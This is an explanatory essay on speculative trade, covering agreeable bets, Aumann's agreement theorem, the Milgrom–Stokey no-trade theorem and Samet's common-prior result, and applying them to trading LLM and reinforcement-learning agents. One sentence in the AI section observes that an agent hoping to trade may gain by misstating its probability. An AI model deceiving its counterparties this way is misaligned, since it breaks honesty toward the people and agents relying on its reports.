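# Speculative trade among learning agents with differing beliefs

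## Speculative trade and the beliefs behind it

Speculative trade is exchange that happens only because the parties assign different probabilities to the same events. Economists have argued since the 1970s about when it can happen, mostly with stock and futures markets in mind. Anyone offered a bet has reason to wonder why the other side wants it. This problem now also arises for AI agents that learn from observations, arrive at different forecasts, and could trade on them with one another or with their developers.

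Two agents with different beliefs can both expect to gain from the same bet. Suppose one agent thinks the probability of rain on Saturday is 0.7 and the other thinks it is 0.4. The second agent sells the first a contract for 0.55 that pays 1 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. The buyer thinks the contract is worth 0.7 and so expects to gain 0.15. The seller expects to pay out 0.4 on average and so also expects to gain 0.15. But whatever one agent gains, the other loses. The buyer gains 0.45 from the seller if it rains, and the seller gains 0.55 from the buyer if it stays dry.

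The buyer and seller would both have expected to gain at any price strictly between 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.55 splits the perceived gain evenly. They both expect to gain only because their forecasts differ. If they shared a single probability *p*, the buyer would expect to gain *p* − 0.55 and the seller 0.55 − *p*, so at most one of them could expect a profit. This is an example of an agreeable bet, in which the payments sum to zero and every party expects to gain, given its own information.

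The example assumes that each agent infers nothing from the other's willingness to trade. Morris shows in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* that when two people have different starting beliefs and each also has private information, each will bet for or against an event only at sufficiently favourable odds, and will take neither side at odds in between. The gap between 0.7 and 0.4 may therefore be too small to produce a trade if each agent suspects that the other knows something it doesn't.

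### Other reasons to trade

Most trade doesn't require disagreement. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two trades. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice values an apple at two bananas and Bob values a banana at two apples, so she swaps her banana for his apple. In the second, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks the probability that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year is 2/3 and Bill thinks it is 1/3, so they bet their dollars on it. The two economies are mathematically identical, with "money if oil costs more than $100" and "money if it doesn't" in place of the two fruits. The difference is that at least one of Ann and Bill must be wrong about oil, whereas a preference for apples cannot be mistaken.

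*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference between trading on taste and trading on belief with a ring that its owner will sell for $100. One buyer wants the ring because he finds it beautiful, and another because he thinks it foretells the future. In the second case, the seller thinks the ring has no such power and would have kept it if she had agreed with the buyer.

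Traders can also disagree without the disagreement driving the trade. In an example that both papers use, Agnes has an idea for a company and puts its chance of success at 0.9, but does not want to risk her own $1 million on it. Barry, a venture capitalist, puts the chance at 0.3. He supplies the million in return for half the profit, or $4.5 million if the company succeeds. Gayer and colleagues calculate that Barry gains on average at any probability above 1/5.5, or about 18%, and Agnes gains at any probability above zero, so they would still sign if both put the chance at 0.5. Gilboa and colleagues turn this into a test, which a deal passes if there is a single belief under which all parties would still want it. Agnes and Barry's deal passes, but the rain bet fails because no single probability gives both sides a gain.

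Real positions often mix the motives, and Simsek, in *Financial Innovation and Portfolio Risks*, has a model that separates the parts. Two traders have incomes that move in exactly opposite directions, so each could cancel its risk by trading a security that tracks those incomes. They also disagree about the security's average payoff, which one puts at +ε and the other at −ε. In the simplest version, with no trading costs, the optimist's holding is

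−1 + ε/θ,

where θ measures the trader's dislike of risk. The −1 is the hedge: with no disagreement, the trader sells one unit and bears no risk. The ε/θ is the bet. Once ε exceeds θ, the trader buys where hedging called for selling, and ends up with more risk than it had before the market opened.

Noise traders trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value and so can lose to informed traders. The term comes from finance, where Black (1986), in *Noise*, used it for people who trade on noise as if it were information. Black thought that as a group they lose money most of the time, and that their losses make it worthwhile for others to seek out information. The boundary between noise trading and speculative trade is not sharp. Someone who mistakes a rumour for news holds a badly founded belief, while someone who trades for the thrill need not hold any belief about the asset. Lubensky and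 Smith (2014), in *Learning from Speculating and the No Trade Theorem*, add that a trader may also accept a poor bet to find out whether it is any good at trading.

### Where different beliefs come from

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it makes its observations, and its posterior is the set it assigns after updating on them. Under Bayesian updating, the posterior probability of an event A after observing E is the prior probability of A and E together divided by the prior probability of E.

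*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Two people initially treat every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so each puts the chance of heads on any toss at 1/2. Each then tosses the coin once in private, and one sees heads while the other sees tails. Under the prior, two heads in a row have probability 1/3, so the person who saw heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The person who saw tails puts it at 1/3. If they tell each other their posteriors, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

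The standard model of such situations, as Hanson (2006) describes it, has a set of possible states of the world, a prior for each agent, and an information partition for each agent at each time. An information partition groups together the states that the agent cannot tell apart. Aumann's example has four equally likely states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first agent can tell only whether the state is in {*a*, *b*} or in {*c*, *d*}. The second can tell only whether it is in {*a*, *b*, *c*} or is *d*. If the true state is *a*, the first agent knows only that it is *a* or *b*, and so gives the event "*a* or *d*" a probability of 1/2. The second knows only that it is *a*, *b* or *c*, and so gives the same event a probability of 1/3.

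Each agent also knows the other's number. The first knows that the second considers {*a*, *b*, *c*} possible, and the second knows that the first's number is 1/2 in every state. But the numbers are not common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on indefinitely. The second agent cannot rule out *c*, and in *c* the first agent could not rule out *d*, where the second's number would be 1. So the second agent does not know that the first knows its number. A public announcement removes gaps of this kind, because an event becomes common knowledge if both agents see it happen and see each other there.

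Agents have a common prior if they all start from the same probabilities over the states, so that only different information can make their beliefs differ. The two coin tossers have a common prior. Because the states include the signals that agents will receive, agents can agree about the outcomes and still lack a common prior. In an example from *Trade and Information* (Morris, 2009), Alice and Bob agree that two outcomes are equally likely. Alice will see a signal about which one is coming, which she thinks is right with probability 3/4 and Bob thinks is right with probability 2/3. If Bob pays Alice $24 when her prediction is right and she pays him $60 when it is wrong, she expects to gain $3 and he expects to gain $4.

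The 0.7 and the 0.4 in the rain bet could have come from different information or different priors. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, add a third source of disagreement, which is distorted updating. For example, an overconfident trader may overreact to its own signal. Two agents with the same prior and the same evidence can therefore disagree.

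An agent's attitude to risk affects how it acts on its beliefs. A risk-averse agent prefers $50 for certain to a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Risk aversion limits the size of speculative bets more than it prevents them. Suppose the buyer of the rain contract values wealth by its logarithm, a common way to model risk aversion. If it has 1, it still buys the contract at 0.55. If it has only 0.6, it refuses, because a dry Saturday would cost it nearly all its wealth, but it would still buy a third of a contract.

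An allocation is ex ante efficient if, before any private information arrives, no change to it could make one agent better off without making another worse off. For example, suppose one risk-averse farmer harvests 100 sacks in a wet year and none in a dry one, another does the reverse, and both think wet and dry years equally likely. Each would rather have 50 sacks for certain, so their starting allocation is inefficient, and agreeing to split every harvest evenly makes it efficient. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, judge efficiency by the traders' own priors, which matters when those priors differ. If one farmer thought a wet year more likely than the other did, both would still want to bet on the weather after agreeing to an even split, and the allocation would be efficient only after they had placed that bet.

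### Three meanings of "profitable"

Both parties to the rain bet call it profitable, and both are correct given their own beliefs. Under the true probability of rain, at most one of them has a positive expected profit. What each actually gains or loses on Sunday depends on whether it rains.

| | Buyer | Seller | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, by own beliefs | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| Expected gain, if the true probability is 0.5 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
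| Realised gain, if it rains | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Realised gain, if it stays dry | −0.55 | +0.55 | 0 |

At a price of 0.55, halfway between the seller's forecast of 0.4 and the buyer's 0.7, the agent whose forecast is closer to the true probability gains on average. At other prices, the agent with the better forecast can lose on average. For example, if the true probability is 0.6 and the contract sells for 0.65, the buyer has the better forecast but loses 0.05 on average.

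Realised gains are a noisy guide to who was right. Suppose the buyer takes 100 independent contracts of this kind at 0.55, each with a true probability of 0.5. It should expect to lose 5 in total, but it will finish ahead about one time in seven. Gains also depend on how much risk a trader bears. *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders* presents a model in which traders with erroneous beliefs earn higher returns than rational investors because they bear more of the market's risk.

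Speculative trade can also have a negative combined payoff. Brunnermeier and colleagues retell a story about two economists who bet $100 on whether a pillow was filled with natural down. One thought the probability was 0.9 and the other 0.1. Settling the bet meant cutting the pillow open, and the winner had to replace it for $50. Each expected to gain $35, although together they were certain to lose $50.

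For many events, nobody can look up the true probability. Gilboa and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure the chance of a war in the Middle East next year the way one can calculate the chances of three coin tosses. They assume instead that some process generates events and that the agents do not know this process, though it may be knowable in principle. On that view, a single bet provides little evidence about whose expectation was sound, but the evidence improves over a long record of bets.

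### Priors and learning in AI agents

Economists devised this vocabulary for people, and it needs some adaptation to fit AI systems. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict text. An LLM agent is an LLM that chooses actions, such as market orders, on its own. The natural candidate for its prior is the forecast it gives before its context (the text it is currently working from) contains anything about the task. Its observations are then whatever enters the context, such as prices, news, messages from other agents, and the results of its earlier trades.

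An agent can learn within a context or through later updates to its model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Within a context, the forecast shifts as text accumulates while the weights stay fixed, and the shift disappears when the context ends unless the agent keeps notes. Weight updates last longer. If a developer trains the model further on its trading records, its starting forecast changes in every later task, much as a Bayesian's posterior becomes the prior for the next observation.

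Models from two companies may disagree because they have different priors or different information, and the distinction is partly a matter of convention. If a model's prior is what it believes when the task begins, the prior includes all the effects of training. If the prior is instead set before training, the training texts count as observations, so two models trained on different texts have different information. The first convention seems more useful for thinking about trade, because an agent can hardly reconstruct another model's training data from the orders that model places. Two copies of one model with the same instructions probably come as close to a common prior as any pair of agents could.

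An LLM's forecasts are not guaranteed to change as Bayes' rule requires. A forecast can change when the question is reworded, or when the model answers the same question a second time, even though no new evidence has arrived. In the scheme of Brunnermeier and colleagues, a disagreement that begins this way looks most like a distortion in updating.

A reinforcement learner, which adjusts its behaviour by trial and reward, may store no probabilities at all. Suppose it keeps one number for the action "buy at 0.55", its estimate of the average reward, and after each purchase moves that number a little way towards the reward it received:

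new value = old value + step × (reward − old value).

The average reward from buying is the probability of rain minus 0.55, so a stored value of +0.15 amounts to a belief of 0.7, and a value of −0.15 to a belief of 0.4. The initial values act as the prior, the rewards and any market data as the observations, and the adjustment rule as the learning. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2005) discusses similar traders, who observe only their own past actions and payoffs. Such an agent's trades do not always reveal its beliefs, because reinforcement learners commonly try actions that look bad in order to learn about them. A trade made for this reason has the motive that Lubensky and Smith describe, so it is not speculative.

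### Four positions

The literature contains four positions on whether agents with differing beliefs will trade on them. Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem supports the view that a common prior rules out such trade, at least when the agents start from an ex ante efficient allocation and it is common knowledge that they all accept the trade. Morris and others argue that agents with different priors can trade, since each may know exactly how the other disagrees and still expect to gain. Fudenberg and Levine argue that learning ends the trade even without a common prior, because at least one agent must be doing worse than it would by not trading and will eventually notice. The fourth position is that even agents with a common prior can trade if they do not reason far enough about why the other side accepted the trade.

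## The case that agents with a common prior will not trade

When one agent offers a bet, the other can infer something about what the first must know to want it. If the two share a prior and can follow each other's reasoning, this inference is enough to ensure that they will not bet with each other. Aumann's agreement theorem and the no-trade theorem of Milgrom and Stokey make this argument precise, and both hold no matter how much the agents' private information differs.

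Aumann's example has four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4. Agent A learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and agent B learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. The true state is 1, so A gives the event {1, 4} a probability of 1/2 and B gives it 1/3. Suppose B offers to sell A, for 0.4, a contract that pays 1 if the event has occurred. A expects to gain 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 from the sale, and B expects to gain 0.4 − 0.333 = 0.067.

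### What each agent learns from the other's acceptance

B would refuse to sell in state 4, because it would know that the event has occurred and that it would have to pay out 1. It would sell in the other three states. So if B is willing to sell, A can rule out state 4.

A learns nothing from this in the true state, because A already knows that the state is 1 or 2. If A had observed {3, 4} instead, it would also assign probability 1/2 to the contract paying, and would buy if it ignored B's motives. But B's willingness to sell rules out state 4, leaving only state 3, in which the contract pays nothing, so A would refuse. B can therefore infer from A's willingness to buy that the state is 1 or 2.

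B's expected gain depended on state 3, one of the two states in which it would have kept the 0.4 and paid nothing. A won't buy in state 3, so B will find a buyer only in states 1 and 2, where the contract pays off half the time. B would lose 0.1 on average, so it withdraws the offer.

Changing the price doesn't help. At a price below 1/2, B loses by the same reasoning, and above 1/2, A never wants to buy. At exactly 1/2 they might trade, but neither would expect to gain. A can't profitably sell to B either, because A would want more than 1/2 and B would pay that much only in state 4, where A would lose.

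Neither agent saw the other's data, but each needed to know what kind of data the other had and what the other would have done in states that did not occur.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann defines common knowledge using the agents' information partitions. The meet of A's and B's partitions is the finest partition in which every cell is a union of A's cells and also a union of B's cells. An event is common knowledge in a given state if it contains the whole cell of the meet in which that state lies. In the example, A's cell {1, 2} overlaps B's cell {1, 2, 3}, which overlaps A's cell {3, 4}, so the meet has a single cell containing all four states. Only what is true in every state is therefore common knowledge between A and B.

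The theorem is that if two agents have a common prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal.

To prove it, let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state, and suppose it is common knowledge that A's posterior for event E is *a* and B's is *b*. M is made up of whole cells of A's partition, and A's posterior is *a* in every one of them. So for each such cell C,

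P(E and C) = *a* × P(C).

Adding these equations over the cells in M gives P(E and M) = *a* × P(M), which means *a* = P(E | M). The same steps for B give *b* = P(E | M), so *a* = *b*.

The proof uses common knowledge when it takes A's posterior to be *a* throughout M, not just in the cell A observes. It uses the common prior at the end, where both sums have the same P. If the agents had different priors, *a* would be A's prior probability of E given M and *b* would be B's, and the two could differ. But the agents need not have started from the same prior. Hellman and Pintér (2024) point out in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* that, for behaviour, it matters only whether their posteriors could have come from one.

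In the example, B's posterior is not common knowledge because it is 1/3 in three states and 1 in the fourth. Its average over M is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as A's.

### Announcing beliefs in turn

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two agents with a common prior and finite information partitions will reach the same posterior if they repeatedly tell each other their current posteriors and revise them. After each announcement, the listener discards every state in which the speaker would have given a different number. With finitely many states, this can happen only finitely often. Once announcements rule out no more states, the posteriors are common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

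| Announcement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A: 1/2 | Nothing, since A would give this number in every state |
| B: 1/3 | State 4, where B would have given 1 |
| A: 1/2 | State 3, where A would now give 0 |
| B: 1/2 | Nothing further, and the two agree |

B changes its mind because A repeats itself. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that, for any number of rounds, there is a case in which both agents repeat their conflicting probabilities until the last round, when they agree.

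Such standoffs depend on coincidences in the prior. Here, A's posterior is 1/2 in both of its cells. If the prior probabilities were 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, A would announce 0.52 after observing {1, 2} and 0.5 after observing {3, 4}, so B would know from the announcement which cell A had observed. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that in almost all cases the agents reach in a single step the posterior they would have reached by sharing their information directly.

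In exceptional cases, agents agree without learning what they jointly know. *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (Tirole 1982) gives an example in which two traders each toss a fair coin and see only their own result, and an asset pays 1 if the results differ. Each trader values the asset at 1/2 whatever its own result, so they agree immediately and learn nothing, although their two results together determine the payment.

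The same process works when the agents discuss a bet and never mention probabilities. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) assumes that the two agents share a prior and that each knows what the other can observe. Discussing whether a proposed bet is acceptable then reveals enough to make it unacceptable. In the example, A would say that it will buy at 0.4, and B would say that it will sell. A would then say that it still wants to buy, and B would say that it no longer wants to sell.

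### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey's theorem covers agents who may dislike risk and may exchange many things besides bets on one event. In the theorem, each state of the world has two parts. One part, θ, affects what traders own or want. The other, *x*, doesn't, but may carry information about θ. For grain traders, θ could be the size of the harvest and *x* the reports they receive on the crop.

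The theorem has four main conditions:

- Every trader is risk-averse or risk-neutral.
- The starting allocation is ex ante efficient, at least as far as contracts that depend only on θ are concerned.
- The traders agree on how likely each signal *x* is for any given θ.
- After the traders receive their private information, it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that every trader is willing to accept it.

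Under these conditions, every trader is indifferent between the proposed trade and no trade. If all of them are strictly risk-averse, they cannot agree on any trade.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that everyone accepts the trade, that this is common knowledge, and that at least one trader strictly gains from it. Let M again be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Before any information arrived, the traders could have signed a contract to carry out this trade if the state is in M and to do nothing otherwise. M is a union of cells of each trader's partition, and in each of those cells the trader expects to do at least as well with the trade as without it. Averaging over the cells shows that, when signing the contract, no trader would have expected to lose and at least one would have expected to gain.

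Payments under this contract may depend on the signals as well as the harvest, but we can replace the payments for each harvest with their average over the signals. The traders agree on how likely the signals are given the harvest, so they agree on the averages. Since none of them likes risk for its own sake, none objects to the change. The new contract depends only on the harvest θ and improves on the starting allocation, which contradicts the assumption that the starting allocation was efficient.

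If the traders are strictly risk-averse, the argument also rules out trades that leave everyone indifferent. A strictly risk-averse trader who is indifferent between a risky trade and no trade would strictly prefer to make half the trade. Half the trade would then be an improvement, which contradicts efficiency.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge of acceptance | Every trader accepts throughout M, so the trade can become a contract signed in advance | Someone trades without knowing what the other side's acceptance implies |
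| Efficient starting allocation | The advance contract contradicts it | Traders still have risks to share or bets to place |
| Agreement on what signals mean | Everyone computes the same average payments | Traders bet on the signals themselves |
| No love of risk | Averaging the payments hurts nobody | Someone accepts a fair or even a losing gamble |

In the four-state example, M contains all four states, so B would have to be willing to sell even in state 4. Before either agent learned anything, the contract was worth 1/2, so selling it for 0.4 would lose B 0.1 on average. B therefore cannot expect a gain in every situation it might face.

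A common prior guarantees that traders agree on what signals mean, but Milgrom and Stokey's theorem doesn't require a full common prior. Two grain traders can hold different beliefs about the harvest, provided they interpret crop reports in the same way and have already placed every bet on the harvest that they want. New private information then gives them no reason to trade again. The theorem therefore allows speculative trade at the start, but not a new round with each piece of private news. It doesn't cover Morris's Alice and Bob, because they disagree about how often Alice's signal is right.

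Milgrom and Stokey show that if markets reopen after the information arrives, there is an equilibrium in which nobody trades but the change in prices still reveals everything the traders jointly know. For example, the contract on {1, 4} would open at 1/2 and, in state 3, fall to 0 without a sale. Earlier economists had argued that an individual with private information could still profit because one trader is too small to affect the price. Milgrom and Stokey answer that any attempt to speculate on the information puts it into the price.

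They acknowledge that this leaves unclear why traders would pay to collect information they can't profit from, and how that information gets into prices when nobody trades on it. They think only a model of how prices form can answer these questions.

### Speculation in a market

Tirole applies the argument to a market in which traders see a price but do not discuss the trade. He calls a market purely speculative if the traders' gains sum to zero and nobody can use the market to hedge. Each trader can stay out, so its expected gain, given its own signal and whatever it infers from the price, is at least zero. The average of these expected gains over all the signals it might have received at that price is therefore also at least zero. Because the traders share a prior and their gains sum to zero, these averages sum to zero across traders, so each average is zero. Since none of the expected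 gains is negative, they must all be zero, and no trader expects to gain after any signal. Risk-averse traders therefore stay out, while risk-neutral traders may trade but expect no gain from it.

He gives the example of a seminar speaker who is ready to bet that a proposition is true. Members of the audience who know nothing about it won't bet against someone who has worked on the topic. Only someone with a counterexample will, so the speaker shouldn't offer the bet. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) studies private information that is decisive in this way because it reveals a security's true value, and relates it to insider trading and to markets with little liquidity.

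Tirole also deals with people who buy an asset only to resell it. Suppose a share pays a dividend of 1 every period, and traders value money next period at half as much as money now. All its future dividends are then worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Two traders could still sell it back and forth at 2, then 3, then 5, then 9. Each purchase looks fair by itself. For example, someone who pays 2 receives a dividend of 1 and a resale price of 3 one period later, and that total of 4 is worth 2 now.

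The two traders' plans are inconsistent, however, because each is counting on the other to be the last buyer. The original owner can secure 2 by selling and never buying back. The other trader can secure 0 by buying once, reselling at 3 and leaving. Those gains add up to 2, but the share is worth only 1. Tirole proves that if there are finitely many traders and they all plan ahead, the price cannot exceed the value of the dividends. But an endless supply of new traders can keep such a bubble going.

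### If the theorem is right, why is there so much trade?

Real markets trade in large volumes, and much of this trade looks like betting on prices. Tirole himself remarks that stamps, coins, paintings and diamonds seem to sell consistently for more than their fundamental value. Prices in laboratory markets also fall short of the theory's predictions. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) summarises a study of 664 experimental markets by Page and Siemroth (2021), who found that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information.

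The theorems are valid, so if both sides strictly prefer to trade, one of the assumptions must be false. Tirole lists four conditions that would allow speculation: risk-loving traders, traders with different priors, noise traders who buy or sell regardless of price, and traders who want to hedge. A defender of the common prior can explain speculation by the last two. On this view, informed traders can profit only if noise traders or hedgers are also in the market.

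Tirole shows that the informed traders' expected gain comes from holders who sell at whatever price they can get. Suppose these holders sell *x* units in total. The informed traders dislike risk, so they buy only at a discount to the asset's expected value, and together they buy *k* units for each unit of money of discount. The discount must therefore be *x*/*k* for all *x* units to sell. The buyers expect to gain *x* × *x*/*k* = *x*²/*k* in total, and the sellers expect to lose the same amount. With *x* = 10 and *k* = 50, the discount is 0.2 and the expected transfer is 2.

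Noise traders can also get informed traders to trade with each other. This happens in the four-state example if A can't see who is selling. Four times in five the seller is someone who needs cash and would sell for 0.4 in any state. Otherwise it is B, who still refuses in state 4. If A has observed {3, 4}, an offer is only weak evidence against state 4. The probability of state 4 drops from 1/2 to 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, so buying at 0.4 is still worthwhile. A therefore buys in every state, B learns nothing from its purchases, and B keeps selling in states 1, 2 and 3. Averaged over all states and sellers, A gains 0.07, B gains 0.01, and the cash seller loses 0.08. A loses on average when the seller is B, but buys anyway because it can't tell B from the cash seller.

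This reply is coherent, and it has a testable implication that in a zero-sum market, informed traders as a group cannot gain more than noise traders and hedgers lose. Hedgers have a reason to keep accepting losses, since they get insurance in return. Noise traders get nothing comparable, so the explanation needs either a steady supply of new ones or old ones who don't learn. The theory doesn't establish that these groups are large enough to account for the volume of real trade. High volume shows that at least one of the assumptions fails, but it doesn't show that the common prior fails or that traders doubt one another's rationality.

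Another objection is that common knowledge is too strong an assumption. A post on the Alignment Forum, *contra common knowledge*, argues that it never occurs in the real world. That is a serious problem for the general proofs, which rely on an unlimited chain of knowing what others know. But particular bets can fail after only a few steps of this reasoning. The sale at 0.4 failed once B had worked out what A would infer from B's willingness to sell.

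### What two AI agents would need

Suppose two copies of one LLM act as A and B. One receives a file that shows whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the other receives a file that shows only whether the state is 4. As copies, they start with nearly the same prior. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making agents' reasoning easier to audit, cautions that agents built on one base model "only approximate the common-prior setting". If a difference in wording or random sampling makes their starting forecasts differ by 0.02, they could bet against each other. The expected gain per contract would be small, and a trading fee might cancel it, but risk-neutral agents with no limit on their positions could still bet heavily.

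Copies do have one advantage over strangers, because A can predict what B would do in state 4 by asking what it would do itself with B's file. But A has to know what kind of file B has. If A doesn't know that B can recognise state 4, A can't infer from B's willingness to sell that the state is not 4.

The agents also have to update correctly. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) points out that the classical agreement results assume perfect Bayesian updating from a correct prior that both sides know, which computers cannot in general do in a reasonable time. The number of messages is less of an obstacle. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) cites Aaronson's result that two agents can bring their expectations within ε of each other, with probability 1 − δ, after at most on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages, however complicated the prior. For a gap of 0.1 and a probability of 90%, that is on the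 order of 1,000 messages.

Recent work replaces perfect updating with calibration, which means that events an agent gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested this on pairs of LLM agents that saw different parts of the same maze and sent each other either a proposed move or a probability for each move. Probabilities that the models wrote down were often no more useful than proposed moves, but correcting them for systematic bias improved decisions across the models tested. The inference in the four-state example is just as sensitive to bias, since B rules out state 3 only because A would have announced 0 there. If A tended to shift its answers towards B's last number, B would need to know this and correct for it.

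Orders in a market carry less information than probabilities. An order to buy at 0.4 shows only that the buyer's probability is above 0.4. In an example that Shi and colleagues analyse, agents who exchange exact probabilities for three rounds reach the best decision, while agents who exchange only their preferred actions choose wrongly a quarter of the time. However, the results about announcing beliefs assume honesty, and an agent that hopes to trade may gain by misstating its probability. Orders are harder to fake because an agent that accepts a trade bears the resulting gain or loss.

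Agents may also agree in conversation without changing their beliefs. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined LLM agents that gave up their answer when a unanimous majority disagreed. In three of the four models, the researchers could still find the premise behind the original answer in the internal activity of agents that had given in. A model can represent a premise without believing it, and reinserting the premise restored the original answer only in the Qwen models. Still, an agent that says 1/2 because its partner did might place orders that fit its earlier estimate.

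The developer's choice of reward affects the remaining conditions. If each copy's reward is its own profit, both are risk-neutral and have nothing to hedge, so the starting allocation is efficient. If one copy manages a portfolio that would lose value when the event occurs, it has a reason to buy the contract as insurance. An agent rewarded only for finishing first in a trading contest may welcome risk and therefore accept a bet it expects to lose.

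*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) finds that identical agents "trade", but this is compatible with the no-trade theorem because the paper uses the word for the lack of a stable outcome. Its agents exchange no contract and have no private information. In the model, two players with the same beliefs each commit to an endlessly repeating sequence of moves, and more computing power means a longer repeating block. The players play matching pennies, in which one wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the blocks have the same length, whoever is losing could always switch to a sequence that beats the other's, so there is no stable outcome. If the lengths are *n* and *n* + 1, every position in one block meets every position in the other equally often, so switching sequences in this way no longer helps.

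A developer who wanted to check whether two agents satisfy the conditions would learn little from a log of their stated probabilities. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that two Bayesians with a common prior could produce almost any finite sequence of announcements. For example, both could announce 1/4 twice and then 3/4. The exception is that if one agent announces 0 or 1 and the other does not immediately agree, at least one of them is not reasoning as the theorem requires.

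## The case that different priors make trade possible

A common prior rules out bets that everyone expects to win. Conversely, in any model with finitely many states, if the agents' posteriors could not have come from a common prior, there is an agreeable bet, one that every agent would accept whatever it had observed. This result appeared in Stephen Morris's 1991 doctoral thesis and then in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris, 1994). Yossi Feinberg independently found an equivalent result and published it in 2000.

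Galanis gives an example in which two agents, here C and D, bet on a security that pays its holder 1 in two states and costs its holder 1 in the other two.

| State | Payment to the holder | C's prior | D's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | −1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | +1 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

C learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and D learns whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. Whatever C learns, it believes a loss is twice as likely as a gain, so it values the security at −1/3. D always believes a gain is twice as likely as a loss, so it values the security at 1/3. If C sells the security to D at a price of zero, each expects to gain 1/3.

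With a common prior, bets fell through because an agent would accept after some observations and refuse after others, so its acceptance revealed something about what it had observed. Here, C would sell after either of its observations, so D learns nothing from the offer, and C learns nothing from D's acceptance. They bet even though their combined observations would identify the state.

### Why a missing common prior guarantees a bet

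*Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) proves the result by treating beliefs as points in space. With two states, rain and dry, a belief is a point on a line from 0 to 1. The buyer in the rain bet is at 0.7 and the seller at 0.4. At a price of 0.55, beliefs to the right of the price favour buying and those to the left favour selling. Whenever two beliefs differ, a price can be set between them.

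An agent with private information can have a set of possible priors instead of a single point. Samet counts any distribution that could have produced an agent's posteriors as a possible prior. Each one is an average of the posteriors, weighted by how likely the agent was to make each observation, and any weights are allowed. For example, if the seller is about to see a perfect forecast, its posterior will be either 0 or 1, and the averages of 0 and 1 fill the whole line. No cut can put the whole line on one side and 0.7 on the other, so there is no bet that both agents would always want.

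With three states, beliefs fill a triangle, and with more states they fill a higher-dimensional shape. Each agent's priors still form a closed convex set, meaning one that includes its edges and has no dents or holes. If two such sets do not touch, a flat surface fits between them, and the coefficients in its equation define the bet by giving the payment in each state. After every observation, one agent assigns these payments a positive expected value and the other a negative one, so the second agent takes the opposite side.

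Samet extends the argument to any number of agents, which matters because a group can have a bet that all its members would accept even when no two of them do. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and each of three agents rules out a different one. Each agent receives 1 in the two outcomes it considers possible and pays 2 in the one it has ruled out. The payments sum to zero in every outcome, and all three agents are sure they will gain. No two of them could make a bet that both are sure to gain from, because they both consider one of the outcomes possible, and they cannot both gain in that outcome.

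### What counts as a common prior

Hellman and Pintér show that the exact result depends on which states a common prior must give positive probability. In one example, two agents learn whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. They agree that states 1 and 2 are equally likely given {1, 2}. Given {3, 4}, one agent thinks the two states are equally likely and the other is certain of state 3. A prior that assigns positive probability only to states 1 and 2 is consistent with both agents' posteriors, so they have a common prior in Samet's sense. But if they learn that the state is 3 or 4, they will bet. The agent who is certain of state 3 can offer to pay 2 in state 4 and receive 1 in state 3, and both expect to gain.

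To exclude this bet, the common prior must give some probability to {3, 4} as well. Hellman and Pintér call a common prior universal if it gives positive probability to every set of states that, whenever it occurs, all agents are certain has occurred. They call it strong if it gives positive probability to everything any agent might observe. Each version rules out a different kind of trade.

| The agents have no … | exactly when there is a bet in which … |
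|---|---|
| common prior | every agent expects to gain in every state |
| universal common prior | in at least one state, the agents are commonly certain that they all expect to gain |
| strong common prior | no agent ever expects to lose, and at least one sometimes expects to gain |

In the last kind of bet, one side need only be indifferent. If Bob assigns zero probability to two states regardless of what he observes, he is willing to agree to pay Anne 1 in those states for nothing in return. Anne, however, may observe that one of them has occurred.

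An outsider can exploit the absence of a common prior. In the rain example, a bookmaker could buy the contract from the seller at 0.45, sell it to the buyer at 0.65, and keep 0.20 whether or not it rains. Hellman and Pintér prove a general version, in which every agent accepts a set of such bets and an uninformed outsider expects to profit from them whatever its own beliefs are. The profit comes from the gap between the agents' beliefs and doesn't imply that either agent's beliefs are inconsistent on their own.

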